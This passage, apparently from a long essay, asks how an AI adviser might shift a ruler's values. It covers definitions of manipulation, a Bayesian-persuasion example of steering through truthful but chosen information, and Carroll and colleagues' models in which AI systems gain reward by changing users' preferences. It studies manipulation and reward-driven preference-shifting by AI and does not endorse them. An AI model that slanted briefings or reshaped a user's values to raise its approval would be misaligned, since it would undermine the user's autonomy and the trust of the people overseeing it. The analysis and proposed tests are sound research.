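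If such a warning halved the monthly pull on the president from 2% to 1%, she would end her eighth year with a weight of 51.4 on liberty and would veto the surveillance bill throughout. That assumes the warning works on values as well as attitudes, and never wears off. The participants read it just before a single conversation. A president who heard it on her first day might have forgotten it by her second year, especially if her adviser had been useful in the meantime. She also never notices that something has gone wrong, which is what would prompt her to adapt.

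### A tsar who changed his mind

Rulers' values do seem to change sometimes, as in the well-documented case of Alexander I of Russia. His Swiss tutor, Frédéric-César de La Harpe, taught him the ideas of the Enlightenment. Alexander gave Poland a constitution in 1815, and in 1818 he told its parliament that he hoped to extend similar institutions to the rest of his empire. Yet in 1820, at a congress in Troppau, he joined Austria and Prussia in claiming a right to reverse revolutions in other countries by force. Austria's foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, spent hours talking with him privately there. According to Metternich's papers, Alexander told him that he regretted his earlier conduct and that he, not Metternich, had changed.

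Events and fear probably did more to change Alexander's mind than Metternich's arguments did. Metternich had opposed Alexander's liberal plans for years without much success. Since 1818, a student had murdered a conservative writer, revolutions had broken out in Spain and Naples, and soldiers in one of Alexander's favourite guards regiments had mutinied. The soldiers were protesting against a brutal colonel, but Alexander blamed revolutionaries, which even Metternich doubted. Metternich, who was vain, is also a main source for the claim that he influenced Alexander. Historians disagree about how liberal Alexander had ever been, so he may have valued order all along and changed only his belief about whether constitutions threatened it.

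The sceptics can fairly cite this case, since years of argument achieved little until events intervened. It is less reassuring about an adviser that controls the ruler's news. Metternich had to wait for a mutiny, but an adviser that wrote the tsar's briefings could have found a real plot or riot to show him every week.

Holding office may also change rulers more gradually. *How autocracies unravel*, an article in the business school publication Kellogg Insight, reports research suggesting that in autocracies "things tend to go downhill" and that rulers may become more repressive to stay in power. But this is evidence about conduct, and a dictator can become crueller because he has more enemies to fear, while still caring about the same things.

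### What the sceptics predict

Suppose the invented president's adviser pushes her 0.6 points towards security every month through its briefings. Suppose also that friends, rivals and her own habits draw her back towards a weight of 70 on liberty, so that a fixed share of the accumulated change fades each month. If that share is 2%, the arithmetic is the same as in the original story. Sceptics would expect it to be much larger. The table shows her weight on liberty for several monthly shares.

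| Share of the change that fades each month | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69.4 | 66.6 | 44.3 |
| 3% | 69.4 | 66.7 | 51.1 |
| 10% | 69.4 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| 50% | 69.4 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

The total change can never exceed 0.6 points divided by the rate of fading, so at 50% it stops at 1.2 points however long she serves. She signs the surveillance bill within eight years only if the rate is a little under 3% or lower. A single conversation would look the same at every rate, and the first three rates would be hard to tell apart even after six months. The rate might also fall over time if she came to rely on the adviser for most of what she read, because less would then draw her back to her earlier values.

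Sceptics therefore predict that an AI adviser will have changed a president's values hardly more after eight years than after six months, and that soon after she stops using it, her values will return to what they would have been without it. Their opponents expect the change to keep growing for years.

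## Where honest advice ends and manipulation begins

Some of the ways an AI adviser might change a ruler's values are unobjectionable. A president who comes to care more about security after hearing a good argument has learned something, but her adviser has wronged her if it changed her mind by withholding half the news. Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy depends on this difference, though he left open where to draw the line. Philosophers and AI researchers have since proposed several tests.

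Suppose that in the month before parliament votes on the surveillance bill, the invented president's adviser does three things to make her care more about security:

- It gives her a briefing about a foiled bombing and leaves out the man the police held for a year by mistake. Everything in the briefing is true.
- It tells her the true story of a woman who lost her husband in an earlier bombing, in enough detail to bring her to tears.
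- It argues that people killed or maimed by bombs lose their freedom too, so anyone who cares about liberty should count their freedom as well as that of people under surveillance. Assume that this argument is sound and that she agrees with it after a week's thought.

The argument is rational persuasion, meaning influence through honest reasons that a person can weigh and reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about how much of the influence that falls between those two counts as manipulation.

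### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

The one-sided briefing is manipulation by this definition. The president knows she is reading a briefing, but she doesn't know that the adviser chose its contents to change how much she cares about security, and she can't easily discover a case nobody mentioned. The argument isn't manipulation, because she can see what the adviser wants her to conclude and why. The widow's story is harder to classify. The president notices that it moves her and can guess that it was meant to, but she may not know that the adviser picked this widow from hundreds because it predicted the president would identify with her.

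The definition explains why people resent being manipulated. If the president had known about the selection, she could have discounted the briefing or asked for what was left out. But some manipulation is open. If an adviser reminded her every morning that vetoing the bill would mean having to face the widows, it would be hiding nothing, yet many people would call this a guilt trip and therefore manipulative. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, even if the influence is not. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

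It is also unclear how much has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. A person may not know how an AI system reaches its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even whether a system is operating. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, doubt that knowing any one of these things is essential in every setting. If full understanding were required, almost everything an AI adviser did would be covert, since even its designers don't fully understand it. A reasonable compromise is that the president needs to know roughly what the adviser is trying to achieve and how it selects what she sees.

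Researchers still use definitions of this kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by the shift in the user's beliefs. A sound argument can also shift beliefs, so this measure is useful only once someone has established by other means that the influence was covert.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

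Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each has its ideals. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her decision. Desires should match her own judgement of what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make facts stand out in proportion to their importance. On this account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone further from these ideals, whether or not the attempt is secret.

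Leaving the wrongly held man out of the briefing is manipulation if the adviser considers him relevant to the bill, because it is trying to keep a relevant fact from the president's attention. The widow's story could be either counsel or manipulation. Noggle thought that someone who vividly describes starving children so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight is offering counsel. In his contrasting example, Hansel has agreed to take turns with Gretel in choosing where they eat, but he sulks when her turn comes, hoping that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. The widow's story is counsel if the adviser thinks the president has been neglecting victims, but manipulation if it thinks she already gives them their due weight and wants her to give them more than that. Even the sound argument would be manipulative if the adviser used it while believing it was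 unsound.

These verdicts depend on the adviser's opinion of what is true, relevant and fitting. Noggle considered using objective ideals instead, but there is no agreed method for deciding which facts are relevant or how much anger a situation deserves. In the president's case, somebody would have to settle how much a president ought to care about liberty, which her voters disagree about. He also considered using the ideals of the person being influenced, but the president's ideals change as the adviser works on her. Noggle preferred the influencer's ideals because they make manipulation parallel to lying. A person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also wanted people to be able to tell whether they were breaking a rule against manipulation, and an influencer usually knows his own intentions.

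To decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Other people usually don't know these things, so Noggle thought that a sense of guilt would discourage manipulation better than punishment. That is little help with an AI adviser, whose capacity for guilt is at best uncertain.

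An AI adviser whose bias is an accident of training poses a further problem, because it may not intend to mislead the ruler. AI systems can persuade people without anyone planning it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) recounts how Google's chatbot LaMDA convinced one of the company's engineers in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. On Noggle's 1996 account, unintended influence of this kind isn't manipulation, however large its effect.

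The philosopher Michael Klenk has suggested a definition that fits such systems better. He thinks a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether his method reveals reasons to them. An adviser that had learned to use whatever moved the president, whether or not it gave her a reason, would be manipulating her even if it never aimed to mislead. Telling her the widow's story would be manipulative if the adviser would have told it just as readily in a debate about farm subsidies.

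### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues wrote specifically about AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They didn't settle on a definition but described four features that one might include:

- *Incentive*: changing a person's behaviour or state of mind increases the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence serves some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
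- *Covertness*: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the person is on balance worse off than she would have been without the system's action.

Incentive doesn't distinguish the briefing, the story and the argument, because it comes from the adviser's training and the same adviser produces all three. Intent may not distinguish them either, since the adviser uses all three to make the president care more about security. Covertness singles out the briefing, as it did under the hidden-influence definition. Any other distinction depends on harm, which has to be judged by comparison.

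Comparing the president with her first-day self would count every change as a harm, even though people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues prefer to ask how a person would have changed without the system, which for the president is the no-adviser baseline. Someone still has to decide what "without the adviser" means, since she might have relied on civil servants, newspapers or a competitor's AI, and whether the difference is bad. Whether the adviser harmed her by changing her mind about the surveillance bill depends on whether one judges by her first-day values, which weigh against signing it, or her eighth-year values, which favour it.

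Intent is a useful test because an observer can look for it without reading the adviser's mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep up its influence over a person. Engineers could give the adviser a simulated president who is unmoved by stories and see what the adviser does next. Adapting wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good teacher also tries something new when a pupil doesn't follow. The engineers would learn more from seeing whether the adviser switched to a clearer argument, as the teacher would, or left out more wrongful arrests.

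### Why telling the truth is not enough

A simple rule that lets an adviser say anything true may still leave room for manipulation. Burtell and Woodside conclude that none of the remedies they consider for AI persuasion, including truthful AI, is airtight. A model from economics shows how far an adviser could steer a ruler without making any false statements.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation honestly but can choose what to investigate. The same numbers fit a president deciding whether to order arrests over suspected plots. She knows that 30% of such plots are real, and she acts if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. She would never act without further information, and would act 30% of the time if she always knew the truth.

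Suppose the adviser wants the ruler to act as often as possible. It chooses a screening test that flags every real threat and three in seven harmless cases. It tells her exactly how the test works and reports every result accurately. The table shows what happens in 100 suspected plots.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Harmless | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

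Half of the alarms are real, so an alarm raises her estimate from 30% to exactly 50%, and she acts. She acts 60% of the time, twice as often as she would if she knew the truth, even though she reasons perfectly, knows the rule, and knows that the adviser chose it to make her act.

She also gains nothing from listening to the adviser. When she follows its reports, she decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, acting on the 30 real threats and leaving 40 harmless cases alone. If she ignored the adviser and never acted, she would also be right 70 times, because 70 of the cases are harmless. A better test could have made her right every time.

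The adviser passes the hidden-influence test because nothing is hidden. It also passes the harm test when compared with having no adviser, but not when compared with an adviser that used the best available screening test. On Noggle's account, the verdict would depend on whether the adviser avoided the better screening test to keep her from learning facts it thought relevant. The example assumes that she has no other source of information, since a rival agency with a more accurate screening test would spoil the adviser's plan.

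### From what she notices to what she values

This model concerns beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't change how much the judge gains or loses from each outcome, which is the model's equivalent of her values. The adviser's influence on beliefs is also limited. If the president knows the rule and reasons correctly, her estimates of 50% after an alarm and zero otherwise average out to the true figure of 30%. The adviser can change how often she acts but can't make her think that plots are more common overall than they are.

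A ruler who knows how her adviser selects information may be able to correct her beliefs without undoing the effect on her values. Suppose that 20 incidents a month bear on a surveillance bill. Ten are attacks or near misses, and in the other ten the police wronged somebody. The adviser briefs her on all ten attacks and near misses but only three of the police cases, so about 77% of what she reads favours security. If she knows the selection rule, she can work out that there were seven more police cases and correct her estimate of how common they are. But how much she cares about wrongful detention may depend on the cases she has read about in detail, and she still hasn't read about those seven.

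The adviser could be equally selective about moral considerations. Whenever a security measure came up, the adviser could ask how many lives it would save but never what it would be like to live under. Both are fair questions. A president who heard only the first for eight years might come to treat it as the one that matters, without acquiring any false beliefs.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people form preferences partly through what they do and notice, and that tools direct their attention to some things and away from others. They consider it plausible that lasting changes in attention alter what people seek. They also describe abstract values as relatively persistent, so an adviser that controlled a ruler's attention would probably change her immediate wants and plans more easily than her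 basic commitments.

### When a change of values is legitimate

In the essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann addresses a broader question than manipulation, arguing that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values or preventing legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about. Asking whether the new values are better is confusing, because the person's standard for judging them has changed as well.

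Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps offering them. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate because of how much each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is mixed, since nobody forced Finley to watch but the system's owners had commercial reasons for what it showed.

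The president is most like Finley. She could have stopped the process at any time by dismissing her adviser, but that ability was worth little because for nearly six years she didn't know the process was happening. If the engineer had shown her the lean in her first month, and she had kept the adviser and checked her own views from time to time, her later concern for security would have been closer to Daniel's love of jazz.

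Control over the process can't be all that matters. Parents can't stop halfway if they dislike how parenthood is changing their values, yet few people would call the result illegitimate. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and doesn't expect it to settle every case.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by building an adviser that kept the president's weight on liberty at 70. Such an adviser would have to steer her away from the sound argument about victims' freedom, and from anything else that might properly change her mind. By Ammann's standard, it would fail her too, because it would prevent legitimate change.

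### The sincere adviser who is wrong

Suppose the adviser has no hidden aims. It has studied moral philosophy and concluded that security matters more than liberty. It tells the president this, gives its reasons, invites her objections and answers them well enough to convince her, but its conclusion is wrong.

On Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. But Noggle thought sincere influence could still be harmful. He argued that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears might be worse than someone who only pretends to share them, because the sincere one really holds the pernicious beliefs. He thought the appropriate response was refutation and education.

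The adviser's arguments may be hard to refute if it argues much better than anyone who disagrees with it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but people have no agreed way of checking a moral argument, and mostly rely on whether it still convinces them after reflection. That works only if sound arguments are more convincing than unsound ones. Suppose half of the arguments the adviser might put to the president are sound, and she finds 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones convincing. When an argument convinces her, there is a 75% chance that it is sound. If the adviser is so eloquent that 90% of the unsound ones convince her too, the chance falls to 50%, and her being convinced is no longer evidence that an argument is sound.

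The figures are invented, but the problem can arise without dishonesty. An adviser that argues as well as it can for everything it believes will make its mistakes as convincing as its insights. Human thinkers have also misled rulers this way. The divine right of kings, which Burtell and Woodside give as an example of an idea that strengthened the powerful, presumably had many sincere defenders. Its opponents could argue roughly as well, and they eventually prevailed in most countries.

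Calling this adviser manipulative would be a mistake, because the same charge would then apply to any adviser who changed the president's mind and turned out to be wrong, even an honest minister. She is in danger here because she depends on a single source of moral argument that she can't evaluate.

### What developers' rules require

AI companies' rules for their models combine several of the philosophers' tests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It permits appeals to emotion only where they are accurate and relevant, much as Noggle would. It counts deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as dishonesty. It also draws on the idea of hidden influence by treating influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that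 something has gone wrong. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through selective emphasis or omission.

Both sets of rules would allow the sound argument and forbid a briefing that the adviser had deliberately slanted. They are less effective against an unintentional slant. An adviser that had learned to regard wrongful detentions as minor would leave out the detained man because it sincerely judged him irrelevant. It would recognise no agenda of its own and have nothing it was uncomfortable disclosing. It could follow every rule that depends on its own sense of relevance and still give the president one-sided briefings for eight years.

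This line is also hard to draw in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques if someone uses them "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a reading under which an AI system can have the necessary intent without reasoning or planning as a human does. Manipulation would count if it happened systematically rather than by chance. The paper accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

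The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists "influence and manipulation" under risks from malicious use and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. If a president's AI adviser is biased by accident, there is no malicious user, so her case fits better under autonomy, although the one-sided briefings might be identical to those a malicious developer would have ordered.

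### What a usable test would need

A usable test would have to compare many briefings with what the adviser left out of them. Omitting the detained man from one briefing means little if the next omits a foiled bombing. The record of unused documents that Niu proposes would make this comparison possible.

The test also shouldn't rely on the adviser's opinion of what is relevant, or on the opinion of a president it has advised for years. Examiners could instead test a copy of the adviser on matched incidents, such as an innocent man who spends a year in prison and a bomb victim who spends a year in hospital, and check whether it reports both equally often and equally vividly. They would still have to decide which harms are comparable, and sometimes the facts do favour one side. But people who disagree about how much liberty matters could agree on many of the pairs.

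The president's consent could serve as a standard without anyone having to decide what her values should be. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them. On her first day, the president could say that she welcomes arguments for security, wants to hear the best reply to each, and wants to read about every wrongful detention. Her staff could hold the adviser to those terms. A request to relax them in her sixth year would deserve more scrutiny than an ordinary order, because the adviser might have led her to want the change.

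Any such test will make mistakes, and its users need to know how often. Suppose 5% of an adviser's briefings are manipulative, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 briefings, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so about 70% of its warnings would be false. A warning should therefore lead to an inquiry before anyone suspends the adviser. If every warning led straight to suspension, the president would lose much honest advice, including some arguments that ought to change her mind.

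Even an excellent test for manipulation would not catch the sincere adviser with the mistaken philosophy. To guard against that adviser, the president would have to ask capable people who hadn't spent years listening to it to judge its moral arguments before she acted on them.

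## Why serving a person whose preferences change has no fixed target

An adviser that never manipulates anyone still needs a goal. Under Christiano's definition of intent alignment, an aligned adviser tries to do what the president wants. Suppose the invented president's adviser works out every month how much weight she gives to liberty and carries out policies that fit that weight exactly, so she never has reason to complain. After eight years the weight has fallen from 70 to 44, and the country has a surveillance law that she would have vetoed on her first day in office.

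The adviser that leans towards 90 would match her wishes just as closely in all 96 months, but there would be no surveillance law. Both advisers would get full marks if they were graded each month on whether they were serving her current wishes.

An adviser judged only by how closely what a president gets matches what she wants can score full marks either by changing what she gets or by changing what she wants. If nothing could influence her wishes, only the first would be possible, and "do what she wants" would be a clear instruction. Since her wishes can change, the adviser also needs to know whether to serve her past, present or future wishes.

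### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers usually model this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. For the president's adviser, a state might include the budget and the bills before parliament, and an action might be a briefing or a draft speech. A policy, in this technical sense, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function never changes. That is reasonable for chess, because nothing that happens during a game changes what counts as winning, but not for a president, whose preferences can change while the AI is advising.

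*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), published a year after the paper on manipulation, extended the model to people whose preferences change. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a parameter θ (theta), which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how she scores an outcome. Each value of θ has its own reward function. The AI's actions affect both the next state of the world and the next θ.

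In the president's case, θ could be her weight on liberty. Signing the surveillance bill then scores −40 under her weight on her first day and +11.4 under her weight at the end of her eighth year, and the model has no rule for choosing between them. If one policy were best by every reward function she might come to have, the choice of score wouldn't matter. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

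Their θ can include beliefs, moods and hunger as well as values, because the methods that AI systems use to learn what people want don't reliably separate these things. A president who changed her mind about a bill after reading a good study of police work might therefore count as having a new θ. They agree that it seems odd to call this a change in her reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate beliefs from preferences in practice. Their results are about changes in what a person would approve of, whatever the cause.

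### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The ordinary Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. The conspiracy theorist scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more theories at 100.

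Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores, judging each step by the preferences he has when that step begins. If it always leaves him alone, it earns 10 a step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 on the first step, because Bob still has his ordinary preferences when that step begins, and earns 100 on every later step, for a total of 100*n* − 200 over *n* steps.

| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
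|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If a system is scored on Bob's satisfaction at each moment, changing his preferences earns a higher total score once the planning horizon is longer than two steps. This is true even if the system's objective places no value on a world full of conspiracy theorists.

The ordinary Bob gives one very bad score at the start, which discourages a short-sighted system from changing him. The president approves of every small shift, so a system can change her slowly without ever getting a very bad score.

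### What counts as influence

Any claim that an AI has influenced someone requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with an inaction policy, under which it does nothing at every step. This is a formal version of the no-adviser baseline. The person's preferences would still develop under inaction, perhaps in several possible ways with different probabilities. Carroll and colleagues count the AI as influencing her if its policy changes any of those probabilities.

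An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and others reserved the word "incentive" for cases where a system gains by controlling something. The broader definition also covers side effects, so an adviser could have an incentive to influence the president even if her values changed only as a by-product of good service. An adviser whose bias arose by accident in training certainly influences the president.

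The definition doesn't imply that influence is bad. A language teacher influences pupils who come to love French novels.

### When changing the person pays

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that generalises the story of Bob. It concerns a person with two possible sets of preferences, in a model where nothing happens by chance. The AI can switch her from the first set to the second, and she can never switch back. Suppose the best long-run average score per step that the AI can earn is higher if she is changed than if she is not. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises her total score, with each step scored by the preferences she holds at that step, will change her.

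The proof relies on the fact that the downside of changing someone occurs once, while the benefit recurs at every later step. For example, a president might find her job painful because she cares about both liberty and security. She rates her adviser's work 6 out of 10 each month, but would rate it 7 if she cared only about security. If changing her values lost the adviser 12 points of approval in total, the adviser would break even after a year and be 36 points ahead by the end of a four-year term. A smaller monthly gain or a larger initial loss would only delay the break-even point.

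The theorem is narrower than this suggests. It assumes an irreversible change, so it doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers whenever the system leaves him alone. It also doesn't cover a president with dozens of intermediate values, although the same arithmetic may apply to her. It gives no general figure for how long is long enough. It describes the best policy, which a real training process may not find.

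Making the AI short-sighted rules out plans that take a long time to carry out and removes the reward for changes whose benefits come late, but it also hides the long-term harms of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a recommendation system can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait scores better at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so a system that optimizes only for the next step chooses it, while one with a longer horizon chooses news. YouTube lengthened its system's horizon partly for this reason.

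An adviser that seems short-sighted can still act as if it were planning ahead. Suppose it chooses one briefing at a time, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the highest approval at the end of the president's term, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on what happened. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole term.

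### Eight rules for whose wishes count

If changing the horizon can't solve the problem, changing the objective might. The paper compares eight rules for choosing which preferences to use when scoring each step, and tests them on several examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate the life.

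The table shows what an AI following each rule would do to Bob and to Derek. The results for Bob apply if he starts out as his ordinary self and the horizon is longer than two steps. Most of the names in the first column are from the paper.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
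| Final | Those he has at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
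| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| No self worse off | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the constrained rule and the rule that no self may be worse off spare both men. Both rules require the AI to do nothing, which would be impractical in government.

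### Judging by present wishes

The real-time rule has an attractive justification: the person living through a moment should judge it. Video recommendation systems that try to maximise clicks over a long period follow something like this rule. Its defenders could accept the result in Bob's case because, if the numbers are right, he is much happier as a conspiracy theorist, and his earlier disgust lasted only one step.

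A second example from Carroll and colleagues makes this harder to accept. A person initially scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0. Once the AI has influenced her, she is easier to please and scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both before and after the change, she would rather the AI did nothing. But over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, whereas influencing her at every step except the last earns 185. Under the real-time rule, the AI should therefore influence her against her wishes, because her changed self scores both options so much higher. A ruler whose adviser had made her easier to please would be in the same position.

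The rule depends on comparing one self's scores with another's, and the surveillance bill shows that there may be little basis for the comparison. Suppose parliament sends the bill to the president at the end of each of her eight years. If a veto counts as zero, she scores zero in total by staying at 70 and vetoing every time, but about 29 points if her adviser pulls her towards 40 and she signs it in the last four years. The rule then favours changing her. If signing counts as zero instead and she gets points for each veto, she scores 320 by staying at 70 and only about 56 if she changes, so the rule favours leaving her alone. The choice of zero doesn't affect what any single version of her prefers, but it determines which version the adviser should produce under the rule.

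If the ordinary Bob gave becoming a conspiracy theorist a score much lower than −100 to reflect a strong objection, as defenders might suggest, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Judging by first-day wishes

If the AI serves only the preferences a person starts with, it can't improve its score by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy. The president's adviser would keep serving a weight of 70 whatever she said later. The first of this rule's three drawbacks is that it entrenches the preferences it starts with, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. If he recovered, it would turn him back against his wishes. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, since each time he would sincerely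 ask to stay as he was.

A ruler might take office the week after a massacre, when she is frightened and gives liberty a weight of only 30. An AI adviser loyal to the values she held that week would try to keep her frightened for eight years. It would never flatter her or indulge a passing mood, and it would treat her recovery from that fear as a problem to correct.

The rule can also lead the AI to change the person. Derek's initial preferences give a high score to his being a poet, so the AI pushes him into that life, and living it turns him into someone who hates it. The AI doesn't aim to alter his preferences, but they change as a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Something similar could happen to a president who took office determined to command the army in person, if commanding it changed her preferences.

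The third drawback is that the AI ignores the misery it has caused. Once Derek is a poet, he scores every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI would act the same way however low this score was. A first-day rule can therefore be arbitrarily bad for the person who has to live with it.

### Judging by final wishes

Letting the person at the end judge everything that came before might seem fairer, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect, but it gives an AI even more freedom to change her than the real-time rule does. With Bob, the system can get a higher score by changing him in a single step. If it leaves him alone, he ends as his ordinary self and gives the step 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he ends as a conspiracy theorist and gives the step 100, and his objection at the time isn't counted.

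The invented president's adviser would do very well by this rule. She decided to keep it after learning of its lean, and it could count that decision as a success. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final rule in one respect, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have won them over.

### Attempts at a compromise

The natural-shifts rule is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the AI. If the president would have recovered from the massacre within a year, the adviser would serve her recovered wishes from then on, however it had changed her actual ones. An AI following this rule would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept dreaming of it on his own. The rule also gives an AI no credit for helping people become wiser than they would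 have been without it.

The constrained rule lets the AI serve the person's current wishes only in ways that don't alter how her preferences develop. For a head of state, this would exclude most of what makes an adviser useful. What she learned from a briefing on prisons might change what she wanted, and so might a well-run health service.

The privileged rule uses one set of preferences that somebody has chosen as the right one. The best-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out what a president would want under those conditions, since nobody can put her in that state and ask her. In practice, somebody would have to choose for her, as the judges did when they ordered the president back to 70. Even the right set of preferences might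 not prevent unwanted influence, because pursuing one fixed set can change the person, as it changed Derek.

### The rule that no possible self may be worse off

The last rule, which the paper calls ParetoUD, gives none of the person's possible reward functions priority over the others. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reward function the person could come to have gives it at least as high an expected total as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must not choose one if another is better according to at least one of these reward functions and worse according to none.

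This rule permits some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and is doing neither, and an AI could push Taylor into either career. Taylor would later prefer whichever career the AI had chosen, but the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore lets the AI push Taylor toward either career but requires it to choose one.

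Few political questions are like Taylor's. Any version of the president who gives liberty a weight above 50 objects to the surveillance bill, and any version who gives it a weight below 50 wants the bill. An adviser that could move that weight across 50 therefore has no unambiguously desirable way to help the bill pass or fail. The paper admits that inaction will often be the only policy left, and suggests this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

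The rule is also awkward for rulers because it counts every self the AI could produce, not only those it does produce. If an adviser could turn the president into someone who enjoys locking up her critics, the rule would let that possible self veto measures that protect them, even if the adviser would never make that change. A more persuasive adviser could produce more selves and would have to satisfy them all, so the rule would forbid it to give some ordinary help that a less persuasive adviser could offer.

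Kanwal and Tran, who build on the 2024 framework, object that the rule makes alignment trivial because inaction always passes. Inaction does always pass the first stage, but it can fail the second, as it does in Taylor's case. Their objection is still fair in practice, because in most disputes between a ruler's possible selves, no action would pass.

### Why no formula can choose

Treating the president's preferences as part of the state of the world, and writing a single reward function that takes them into account, doesn't avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function can always be written once somebody has decided how to score a complete history of events and preferences. The function contains that decision, so writing it down doesn't help anyone make it.

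Another example suggests that no general rule could make this choice correctly. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge would make her energetic, and she would then score being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to show Bob conspiracy theories.

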